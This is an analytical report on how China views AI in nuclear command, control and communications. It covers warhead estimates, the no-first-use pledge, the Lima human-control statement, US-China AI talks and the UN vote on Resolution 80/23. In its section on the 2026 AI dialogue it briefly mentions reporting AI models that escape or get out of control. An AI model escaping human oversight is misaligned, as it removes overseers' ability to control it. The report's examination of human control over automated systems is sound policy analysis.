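# China's position on artificial intelligence in nuclear forces and its reading of arms control treaties and the law of armed conflict

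## China's nuclear forces, who commands them, and where AI could enter

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and is one of nine states with nuclear weapons. Its government says that humans must decide whether to use them, that China will never use them first, and that military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) must obey international law. It is also enlarging its arsenal, building a system to detect incoming missiles, and preparing its armed forces for what they call intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. No single Chinese document explains how these things fit together, so China's position has to be pieced together from what its leaders, diplomats, officers and scholars have written.

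Most of the subject concerns nuclear command and control, which specialists often call NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack, makes a decision and gets an order to its nuclear forces. AI could be used at many points in this system, and the stakes are far lower for software that predicts when a radar part will fail than for software that recommends a launch.

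### The arsenal

In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, estimate the stockpile at about 620 warheads as of July 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same figure for January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Because the same two researchers lead both, the two counts amount to one estimate. As recently as 2019, the total was only about 290, and most of those warheads were for missiles with too short a range to hit the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026).

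The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. That could happen, but American forecasts of China's arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the "low 200s". The Pentagon's estimate of the current total is also uncertain, because Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to silos that China is still fitting out.

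Those silos are the most visible change. Since 2020 China has been building three fields of them in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. All 320 are for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch quickly because they need no fuelling beforehand. Another 30 silos, in the mountains further south and east, are for older liquid-fuel missiles. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, though they accept that it could have happened between pictures. Their estimates for the main delivery systems are these:

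| System | How China bases it | Estimated number | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31 class | Silos and road-mobile launchers | 320 new silos, plus about nine mobile brigades | Most of the continental US (DF-31A) |
| DF-41 | Road-mobile launchers | About 28 launchers | Intercontinental |
| DF-5 | Silos, liquid fuel | 48 silos when construction ends, up from 18 | Intercontinental |
| DF-26 | Road-mobile launchers, nuclear or conventional | About 300 launchers, perhaps 100 nuclear warheads | About 4,000 km, including Guam and all of India |
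| JL-3 | Type 094 submarines, now replacing the older JL-2 | Six submarines with 12 tubes each | About 10,000 km |
| JL-1 | H-6N bombers | About 20 aircraft with up to 20 missiles | Regional |

The purpose of the buildup is disputed. Some US officials see a drive for parity with the United States, although even the 1,500 warheads the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half the current US stockpile. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, argues that China's leaders have always sized the force against whichever country they saw as the main adversary. In Zhang's account, they built the old force against the Soviet Union and found it too small once they began to fear that American precision weapons and missile defences could leave them unable to strike back.

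Where China keeps its warheads matters as much to the question of AI as how many it has. It stores nearly all of them apart from the missiles, in regional depots and a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains. Kristensen and Korda think a few, perhaps up to 34, may now be with operational forces. As long as people have to fetch, move and mount a warhead before anyone can fire it, a computer error alone cannot launch it. Keeping warheads fitted to missiles in silos would remove that safeguard, and preventing a mistaken launch would then depend more on the computers and the people watching them.

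### The pledge and the chain of command

China's fullest recent statement of policy is the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), referred to here as the 2025 white paper. It is written for a foreign audience and covers nuclear weapons, the chemical shells that Japan abandoned in China, outer space, cyberspace and AI. Much of it is advocacy. It repeatedly criticizes "a certain country", meaning the United States, for withdrawing from arms control treaties, and it calls China's nuclear policy the most stable and predictable of any nuclear-weapon state.

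The white paper repeats the pledge that China first made in 1964, "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances", and promises never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. It describes China's approach as "a nuclear strategy of self-defense" and its weapons as "not intended to threaten other countries, but for defense and self-protection". The force is meant to deter a nuclear attack, or the threat of one, and China undertakes to keep it "at the minimum level required for national security". The government has never defined that minimum, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, so no number of warheads would plainly break the promise. The white paper gives no warhead count. It argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, and presents the no-first-use pledge as the most practical form of such openness.

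One sentence in the white paper's nuclear chapter bears directly on AI without mentioning it. The white paper says China is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". A military might want AI for each of these. The passage on military AI comes much later and does not contain the word "nuclear". Anyone who wants the government's view of AI in nuclear command has to guess how the two passages connect.

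The white paper describes command as "highly centralized under a streamlined and efficient process", with units required to carry out the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. The Communist Party commands the armed forces through the Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The white paper does not explain how the Commission's members would decide to use nuclear weapons, or whether the chairman could decide alone. In a report to the April 2026 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, the government says that its forces normally stay at a "moderate" level of alert, that the Commission raises this level if China comes under nuclear threat, and that the forces strike back if China suffers a nuclear attack.

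Most of China's nuclear weapons belong to the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. It was called the Second Artillery Force until 2016. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Dancers at the Knife's Edge* reports that it has added at least 11 missile brigades since becoming a full service. Six regional bases run the missile brigades, and a seventh manages the central stockpile. In a conventional war, the brigades would operate within joint regional commands. A nuclear order would most likely bypass those commands and go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to research cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

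The equipment suits that arrangement. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes an automated network that lets top leaders bypass levels of the chain of command, with several redundant ways of reaching mobile missiles and probably technical locks against unauthorized use. Cunningham judges that China's first priority in nuclear command is strict control by the top leaders, ahead of the system's ability to survive an attack.

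Outside analysts have reconstructed the steps from peacetime to a launch, partly from work published in 2012, so the details may have changed. There are three classes of preparation above everyday readiness. At Class 3, the lowest, the missile bases speed up their launch preparations. At Class 2 they go to maximum readiness. At Class 1 designated base commanders may launch, but only on a formal order from the Commission. One order then sets the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites, and a second authorizes the use of the weapons. If this is right, people at several levels have to act before a missile is launched.

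In 2023 the leadership removed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar in an anti-corruption investigation and replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that the Commission would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Distrust of officers might also make automation more attractive to the leadership, but this is speculation. Leaders who value control this highly may be just as wary of a machine whose reasoning they cannot check.

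### Six functions, and what AI could do in each

The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear command control and communications NC3 in Asia Pacific* defines nuclear command and control by its purpose, which is to let commanders receive data from sensors and advice from the people who interpret it, make decisions, and send orders to the forces to move, go on alert or strike. To see where AI could enter, it helps to split this process into warning, assessment, advice, decision and transmission, and to add the guidance of the weapon after launch.

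Warning is the detection of a possible attack. In 2019 Cunningham found that China had only ground-based radars on its own territory for warning. The Pentagon now says China probably has five early-warning satellites as well. These sensors produce more data than people can monitor, and AI could sort through it, for instance by distinguishing the heat of a missile launch from that of a fire or a civilian rocket. AI can also give a false positive, which is a warning of an attack that is not happening, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real attack. Tuning a detector to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

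Once a sensor has picked something up, officers have to work out how many missiles there are, where they came from, where they are heading, and whether they carry nuclear warheads. AI could merge the tracks from different radars and satellites, predict the points of impact, and estimate the probability of each explanation. Chinese analysts surveyed in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) worry that thin or biased data will lead such systems to wrong conclusions. This worry applies especially to nuclear warning because no one has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the systems on tests and simulations.

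AI could also advise the leaders, and here the line between helping and deciding starts to blur. It could simulate the adversary's next moves, draw up possible responses and rank them. Chinese military writers are very interested in such tools for war in general. Yuan finds them discussing command systems that predict how a battle will develop, war-game simulation, and generative AI that produces material for commanders without being prompted. A leader who has a few minutes and picks the option a program ranked first has formally made the decision, but the program may have shaped much of it.

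The decision to use nuclear weapons is the only function on which China has made an explicit commitment. In the Lima statement of November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control that decision. Without such a rule, a state could let a program choose the response, or have it order a launch whenever the estimated probability of an attack passed a set level.

After the decision, the order has to reach the crews, possibly while the enemy is jamming or destroying the links. AI could reroute messages around damaged parts of the network and detect intruders in it. A network can also be automated without AI, since one that passes an order straight from Beijing to a launch unit may simply follow fixed rules. Even so, such a network removes people who might have questioned a mistaken order, and adding AI would not restore that check.

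AI could help guide a missile after launch, by manoeuvring it past defences or recognizing its target. Yuan notes that Chinese analysts also follow foreign work on launchers that operate with more autonomy. A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use does not clearly cover any of this, because it all happens after that decision.

It is hard to establish how much AI China uses in its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that AI in the nuclear command systems of all nine nuclear-armed states is assumed to do mainly supporting work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and to have no role in launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Early warning is on neither list. Saalman, whose survey they cite, places AI in Chinese radars and early warning platforms, as well as in the DF-26 missile and in hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre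 at very high speed towards a target. Her entries are leads that need confirmation, because official texts are so sparse that she had to rely largely on technical, media and industry reports. Her list also includes the H-20, a bomber that no official source has confirmed to have flown.

### How to weigh Chinese sources

Chinese texts on these matters differ greatly in authority, and quoting a professor as though he were the Central Military Commission is an easy mistake to make. A rough order, from the most authoritative to the least, would be:

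1. Leaders' statements and State Council white papers. These commit the government, and officials choose the wording with care. They are also the vaguest.
2. Foreign Ministry papers, such as the position paper on military AI that China submitted at the United Nations in December 2021. They are reliable on what China will say in a negotiation. They reveal little about what the Rocket Force is buying.
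3. Military textbooks, above all the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. These show what the armed forces teach their officers about deterrence and nuclear counterattack. Saalman finds few concrete details in that edition about how nuclear command is organized.
4. Articles by officers and military engineers, in the armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily* and in journals such as *Command Control & Simulation*. They are good evidence of what the military is thinking about. An author who argues for a capability has not shown that anyone has approved it.
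5. Academics writing for themselves. Some of them may have the ear of officials, but they disagree with one another, and none of them can commit the state.

In the Foreign Ministry, the Department of Arms Control is responsible for AI. The department's pages carry the ministry's papers on AI ethics and on helping other countries build AI capacity, alongside its arms control work. The diplomats who speak for China on AI are therefore used to treaty negotiations, and a phrase such as "human control" in a paper on AI may have been used earlier in weapons talks.

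Sources lower on the list are easy to misread, because a Chinese article on AI in nuclear command is often about the United States. Saalman finds that American systems feature prominently in the technical papers and that much of the academic analysis draws on Western writing. Yuan describes a published Chinese literature on how the United States and Russia are combining AI with their nuclear forces. An author who explains what AI could do for early warning may be describing a threat, recommending that China copy it, or both, and it can be impossible to tell which without the rest of the article.

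No published Chinese document sets out a doctrine on AI in nuclear forces. The government's 2017 plan for developing AI mentions nuclear matters only in connection with security at nuclear power plants. Any Chinese "doctrine" on the subject is therefore an inference, usually made by combining the nuclear policy with general statements on military AI and filling the gaps from articles by officers and scholars. Such an inference can support claims about what China has promised and which ideas its strategists take seriously, but not about which functions of nuclear command use AI today or what instructions the Rocket Force has about trusting a machine's warning. Policy changes are also hard to detect this way, because a new phrase in a white paper may reflect only a change of drafter.

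Official silence about AI in China's nuclear command posts is weak evidence for or against its use there. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the 320 silos in its northern deserts, even though anyone can see them in commercial satellite images, and those images can't show what software a command post runs.

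## What China has promised about human control of nuclear weapons

China's promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use consists of one sentence that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to in Lima on 16 November 2024. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and it is narrower than what the United States had wanted from China a year earlier.

### How the two governments arrived at a sentence

Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, American officials hoped for an agreement to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control, or at least for a formal dialogue about it. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the leaders were about to pledge a ban on AI in drones and in the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis of the failed attempt, quotes the New York Times as reporting that Biden's national security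 adviser, Jake Sullivan, would instead keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

China's caution is a little puzzling, because Washington was asking for a commitment it had already made unilaterally. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Lawfare suggests that this may have made the idea less attractive to Beijing. Washington would have conceded nothing new, and people tend to think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. The two countries had also hardly discussed military AI before. These are guesses about China's motives. A simpler explanation is that the request was very broad. Keeping autonomy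 out of nuclear command could affect radars, satellites and communications networks, all of which China was modernizing.

Other governments also had doubts. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI that other states could join. One clause, based on a commitment Washington had made with Britain and France, was to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Washington dropped the clause from the November version. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained at the United Nations that many governments had welcomed the clause, but that the subject needed much more discussion and Washington did not want to put states off joining.

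There was little outward sign that an agreement between the United States and China was coming. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions, according to the Reuters report *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024). Official talks on nuclear arms had briefly resumed in November 2023 and then stalled, and an American official had complained publicly about China's lack of response.

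According to the White House, Biden and Xi agreed at their Lima meeting on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Renshaw and Hunnicutt write that an official Chinese summary "echoed this point", but they do not quote the summary. Their report is good evidence that both governments put the commitment on record, but it does not show whether they used equivalent words. The wording could matter because Chinese has a common word for a single decision, *jueding*, and another, *juece*, that can also mean the whole process of reaching one. Human control over *juece* in the broader sense would also cover the warning and advice that come before a decision.

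Judging by its wording alone, the English text looks like a compromise. It takes "maintain human control" from the formula that the United States shared with Britain and France, but omits the words about informing and executing decisions. The phrase about prudence and responsibility seems to come from China. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office uses nearly the same words to describe what China had already proposed to other countries, and one of the two documents it cites is the position paper of December 2021. If this reading is right, China got its preferred language on military AI in general, and the United States got a shortened version of its language on nuclear weapons.

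China may have changed its mind between 2023 and 2024, but the Lima statement is weak evidence of this because the commitment China accepted was much smaller than the one it had declined.

### What "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers

The nuclear sentence requires human control without mentioning AI, so a simple trigger wired to a seismometer would violate it just as a neural network would. "Maintain" implies that humans already have this control, so neither side had to admit that its own system needed changing. The sentence also does not specify which humans must have control, so control by a president, a committee or a colonel would satisfy it.

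Under the Lima wording, a person could have "control" of a decision either by making it or only by being able to stop it. The promise also covers only the "use" of nuclear weapons, which does not include raising their alert level. A program that moved China's missile bases from everyday readiness to a higher class of preparation would not break the promise, even though an adversary watching by satellite might take the change for the start of an attack.

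Comparing the Lima wording with the older American one, function by function, gives roughly this:

| Function | Lima: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | US policy since 2022: actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and assessment | Outside it, read literally | Inside it |
| Advice to leaders | Outside it, unless the advice leaves no real choice | Inside it |
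| Target selection | Arguable | Inside it |
| The choice to launch | Inside it | Inside it |
| Authority delegated in advance | Allowed if a human holds the authority | Allowed if a human holds it and humans also carry it out |
| Transmission of the order | Outside it | Inside it |

The American wording also has a loophole, since someone has to judge which actions are "critical". A government could argue that using software to filter radar noise is not one of them. But it would at least have to make that argument, whereas under the Lima wording the question hardly arises.

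Target selection is the hardest function to classify as inside or outside the decision to use nuclear weapons. Any such decision involves a target, and a strike on a remote missile field differs from a strike on a city in its consequences and the reply it is likely to draw. If a leader approved "retaliation" and a program then chose between the two, the program would have made a good part of the decision. The Lima wording can be read this way, but it does not require a government to accept that reading. A government could instead hold that the leader decides only whether to use nuclear weapons, and that targeting is a technical matter which planners mostly settle in peacetime.

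The Lima statement allows the decision to use nuclear weapons to be delegated. If the Central Military Commission dropped its reported requirement of a formal launch order and let a base commander decide alone, a human would still be deciding. The statement does not address the real danger that an officer could go rogue or panic.

The promise does not seem to cover transmission, since a network that carries a leader's order only executes a decision that a human has made. But if a fault or an intruder produced an order that nobody had given, and the crews obeyed it, weapons would be used without any human decision. The promise therefore presupposes a reliable network, although it sets no requirements for how to build one.

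The narrow reading of the whole sentence better describes what China has actually promised. The wider formula had existed since 2022, and the Americans had put it into a public declaration and taken it out again, but the sentence the two leaders agreed to did not contain it. There is still a reasonable case for the wider reading. If everything a leader knows about an attack comes from one program, the leader can still approve or refuse, but it is odd to call this control. A Chinese official who wanted the wider reading could simply endorse it, which would require no change in practice if China already works that way.

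### Three hard cases

Suppose a program detects an attack, recommends a launch and shows the leader that four minutes remain. If nothing is launched without the leader's order, this complies with the Lima statement on a literal reading, because a human still decides, however bad the conditions for deciding. But if the launch goes ahead unless the leader stops it, the leader has only a veto, and weapons could be launched because the leader was asleep, cut off or unable to make sense of the screen. Such a launch would be hard to reconcile with the statement's phrase "decision to use", which suggests a positive act.

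The American wording does not clearly forbid the countdown either, because an officer who read the recommendation aloud to the leader would count as a human in the loop. Neither government's texts set a minimum time for the decision or require that the leader see the evidence as well as the conclusion. Research on how people defer to machines under time pressure could inform such rules.

The deadline is also partly a choice for China. China has pledged to strike only after a nuclear attack, so it can wait for the incoming warheads to land, though it would lose some of its own. A Chinese leader would face a four-minute limit mainly if the leadership had decided to respond before impact.

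In the second case, a program alone judges whether an attack is real, and humans then decide how to respond. The literal wording does not cover warning, so it allows this arrangement. But the judgement matters more for China than for a state that reserves the right to strike first. An American president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons might weigh many things, including a conventional war that is going badly. Under China's no-first-use policy, the decision depends almost entirely on whether someone has attacked China with nuclear weapons. If a program determines that, and the policy already calls for retaliation, the leader's approval is close to a formality.

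It comes close, but leaders could still delay or choose a small response. If they waited until after the first explosions, they would have evidence that doesn't depend on the program, since people can see and measure a nuclear detonation. The problem is worst in the minutes before impact, when the program's output may be their only evidence.

The program could also wrongly dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, in which case nobody would bring the matter to the leadership. A machine would in effect have decided against using nuclear weapons, and the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. This error is much less likely than the opposite one to start a war by mistake, but Chinese planners who worry about losing their ability to retaliate would not regard it as harmless. The American and Lima wordings also differ most clearly in this case. Judging whether an attack is real is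 about as critical to "informing" a decision as any action could be, so the American policy requires a human to be involved, while the Lima statement does not.

The last case is a system that launches automatically if the leadership is destroyed, which strategists often call a "dead hand". Its defenders could argue that humans are in control because humans built the system, set its conditions and switched it on, and so made their decision in advance, much as someone writing a will does.

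This argument is weak. Whoever switches the system on decides that it should launch if certain things happen. The system then has to determine whether they have happened, and its sensors may mistake an earthquake or a communications failure for the end of the government. It is designed to operate when nobody is left to correct it. "Maintain human control" most naturally means keeping that control until the weapons are used, so a fully automatic system would break the promise. A system that only passes launch authority to surviving officers would not, because humans would then decide whether to launch.

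Cunningham finds that strict control by the top leaders is China's first priority in nuclear command, which suggests that China would not want such a system. But the fear that Zhang describes, of an American strike that leaves China unable to retaliate, could give it a reason to want one. No public evidence discussed here shows that China has built such a system.

### "All relevant weapons systems"

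The 2025 white paper does not contain the Lima sentence, although it covers both nuclear weapons and military AI. It was published almost exactly a year after the Lima meeting.

The omission is more significant because the nuclear chapter lists political declarations like the Lima statement, not just treaties. It includes China's 1994 declaration with Russia on no first use and on not aiming strategic nuclear weapons at each other, and the joint statements that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states issued in 2000 and 2022. It also includes a 1998 declaration that, like the Lima statement, was made with the United States, in which the two countries made the same promise about targeting. The Lima statement was not too recent to include, since the chapter mentions diplomacy up to August 2025.

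The drafters may have left out the Lima statement because they were reluctant to acknowledge an understanding with Washington in a document that attacks American policy throughout. They may have considered it an AI matter, while the people writing about AI left nuclear matters to others. Or the government may not want to strengthen a commitment whose limits it has not worked out. Four days after the document was published, China abstained on Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's text on AI in nuclear command. None of this amounts to withdrawing the Lima statement, but it suggests that the government does not treat the statement as a fixed part of its nuclear policy the way it treats no first use, which it regularly repeats.

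The white paper does require, in its passage on military AI, that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". In one respect this goes much further than Lima, because it also covers conventional weapons. A nuclear missile is plainly a weapons system, so a reader could fairly conclude that the requirement covers it. But the government does not explain what makes a system "relevant", and a warning satellite or a computer that ranks options for the leadership may not count as a weapons system.

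The Lima promise concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons, while the stated purpose of the white paper's requirement is to prevent unauthorized actions. A dead-hand system that the Central Military Commission had approved and switched on would break the Lima promise, but on one reading it could satisfy the white paper's requirement, because its actions would be authorized. A drone that picked its own targets without permission would violate the white paper's requirement but not the Lima promise, which does not cover drones.

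The nuclear chapter also emphasizes authorization but does not mention AI. The State Council Information Office cites strict laws and "reliable technical means" that keep weapons safe during storage, transport and training, and claims that these prevent any unauthorized or accidental launch. Storage, transport and training are mostly peacetime activities. The passage does not cover how the leadership would check a warning during a crisis, although a false warning could lead it to authorize a mistaken launch.

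Two other phrases in the AI passage sound stronger than they are. One is that humans should take "the ultimate responsibility", but a leader can be responsible for a launch that a machine began. The other is that human beings "rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war. This is an old idea in Chinese communist military thought and was never a rule about launch procedures. Mao Zedong used it to argue that people and their political will matter more than equipment.

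The white paper discusses AI and nuclear weapons separately. Its passage on AI, combined with the Lima sentence, would support a fairly broad commitment that humans decide on nuclear use and that no part of a nuclear weapons system acts beyond its orders. But this is not enough to credit China with that commitment, because the white paper would have been the place to state it and does not.

### What Xi and Trump added in 2026

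Donald Trump returned to office two months after Lima. He and Xi met in May 2026, and in September Xi made a state visit to Washington. By then AI had become part of the economic agenda. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the preparatory talks on AI as part of that month's trade consultations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the American who pushed for a channel to report AI incidents.

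At the White House on 24 September, Xi argued that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with a post earlier that day in which Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Taken literally, Xi's phrase would cover every AI system, including any in a nuclear command post. But he was responding to warnings that AI in general could threaten humanity, and his phrase is too broad to establish who must check a missile warning.

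The Chinese government's list of results, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention human control of nuclear weapons, and its only reference to nuclear weapons is a line about Iran. The list does include an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Separately, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts there thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

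The two governments described the same results differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced an exchange "by" November, while the Chinese called them the "AI Dialogue" and put the exchange "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a good reason not to assume that American and Chinese summaries of a joint understanding match, including those from Lima.

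The incident channel probably has little to do with nuclear weapons. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify. The clearest Chinese account of the agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster. It draws on conversations with people involved in the talks, including someone close to the Chinese negotiators. The post proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk, on how quickly to report a model that escapes or gets out of control, and on bringing AI into wider exchanges between them. It does not mention nuclear command. Bessent also spoke of serious incidents involving each side's "models", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

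A false alarm from an AI in an early-warning system is in principle a serious AI incident. But a government that reported it would reveal a weakness in its nuclear forces to the country it most wants to deter. If the government called at all, it would more likely use a military line, so the unfinished memorandum on crisis communication is at least as relevant to nuclear risk as the AI channel.

It is unclear who runs the dialogue on the Chinese side. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as integral to "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Arms control specialists use that phrase for a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first or race for more arms. Xi and Trump, however, apply it to the whole relationship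 between their countries, including trade and the fight against drug trafficking. Ten days later a reporter asked the spokeswoman Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* records that she told him to ask the responsible Chinese department. Her answer hints that the Foreign Ministry, whose arms control diplomats know the nuclear question best, is not in charge.

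Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the official account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), which does not mention nuclear decisions. On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Including the Lima sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons would have extended that commitment to Russia. The planned dialogue could still take it up, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no timetable for an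 arms control agreement and no means of verifying one.

There is no public confirmation that the AI exchange due that month took place. On 11 November Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that work on a new round had begun. On 24 November Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as set for November. It may have been delayed, or officials may have met without announcing it.

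## Why China abstained on AI in nuclear command at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no. China abstained, even though the resolution cites the Lima statement and urges other governments to make similar ones. The Chinese delegate's short explanation points most clearly to secrecy about command systems as the motive. China's wider record suggests it is also reluctant to promise human control over anything beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the delegate did not say this.

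### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico wrote the draft and began consulting other governments in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it, and the draft's catalogue entry, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten more sponsors, most of them Latin American. None of the sixteen sponsors has nuclear weapons.

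Mexico introduced the text on 30 October in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament resolutions before the General Assembly does. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and set up no new process. Egypt supported the resolution but thought Mexico had conceded too much. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

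The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has a preamble and four operative paragraphs, which contain the actual requests. In these the Assembly:

1. demands "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated;
2. urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming this and ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out;
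3. calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties;
4. puts the subject on its provisional agenda for autumn 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb, but a resolution of this kind is a recommendation and binds nobody.

Paragraph 1 goes well beyond Lima because it covers all the systems around the decision to use nuclear weapons. People would have to supervise both a program that judges whether an attack is real and the network that carries the order to the missile crews. It is even broader than the American, British and French formula because it is not limited to "critical" actions. It seems to cover even software that filters radar noise, if that software is part of the command system.

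But the resolution is vague about what people have to do. An officer who watches a program run and can switch it off arguably has control and oversight, so the Assembly isn't asking for a human to perform every task.

The Assembly also leaves "command, control and communications systems" undefined. Specialists usually count the sensors that detect an attack as part of nuclear command, but the 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning" separately from "command and control". A Chinese official could therefore argue that the resolution does not cover warning satellites. The preamble weakens that argument because the Assembly expresses concern about distorted "decision-making environments" and less time to respond, dangers that come largely from the warning and advice leaders receive.

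The ban in paragraph 2 on systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" is closer to what China has already accepted. It would rule out a dead hand, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that detects missiles and alerts the leadership. Such a program starts the process that leads to a decision, but so does any automatic alarm, and Mexico is unlikely to have meant to ban those. If the phrase means only that a machine must not make the decision, China could meet this part of the request by repeating the Lima sentence in a policy document.

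### What the nuclear-armed states said

The First Committee voted 115 to 8 on 31 October, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations roll call, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted yes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Most of the other abstainers were American allies, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, so China's abstention did not align it with any recognizable bloc.

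China's delegate explained the abstention after the vote. He found "commendable elements" in the text's principles and in its aim of reducing nuclear risk. But he argued that certain paragraphs "unduly emphasize" the security risks of military AI, touch on "sensitive issues such as nuclear command control and communication systems", and do not do enough to address the legitimate concerns of all parties, particularly the nuclear-weapon states. The only full version of his remarks is in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript made by speech recognition, so the quoted wording may not be exact.

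The other nuclear-armed states that gave explanations had different complaints:

| State | Vote | Main complaint | What its delegate said about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | No | Too little about the benefits of AI | Repeated their commitment to it for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision |
| Russia | No | Premature, and wrong to separate from strategic stability | The term has no agreed definition |
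| China | Abstained | Too much stress on risk, and it touches sensitive systems | Described military AI as "people-centered" and China's nuclear weapons as controllable |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more study, and AI might improve command systems | Humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Leaves out AI risks beyond command systems, and ignores differences in what states disclose | Only humans should take decisions on nuclear use |

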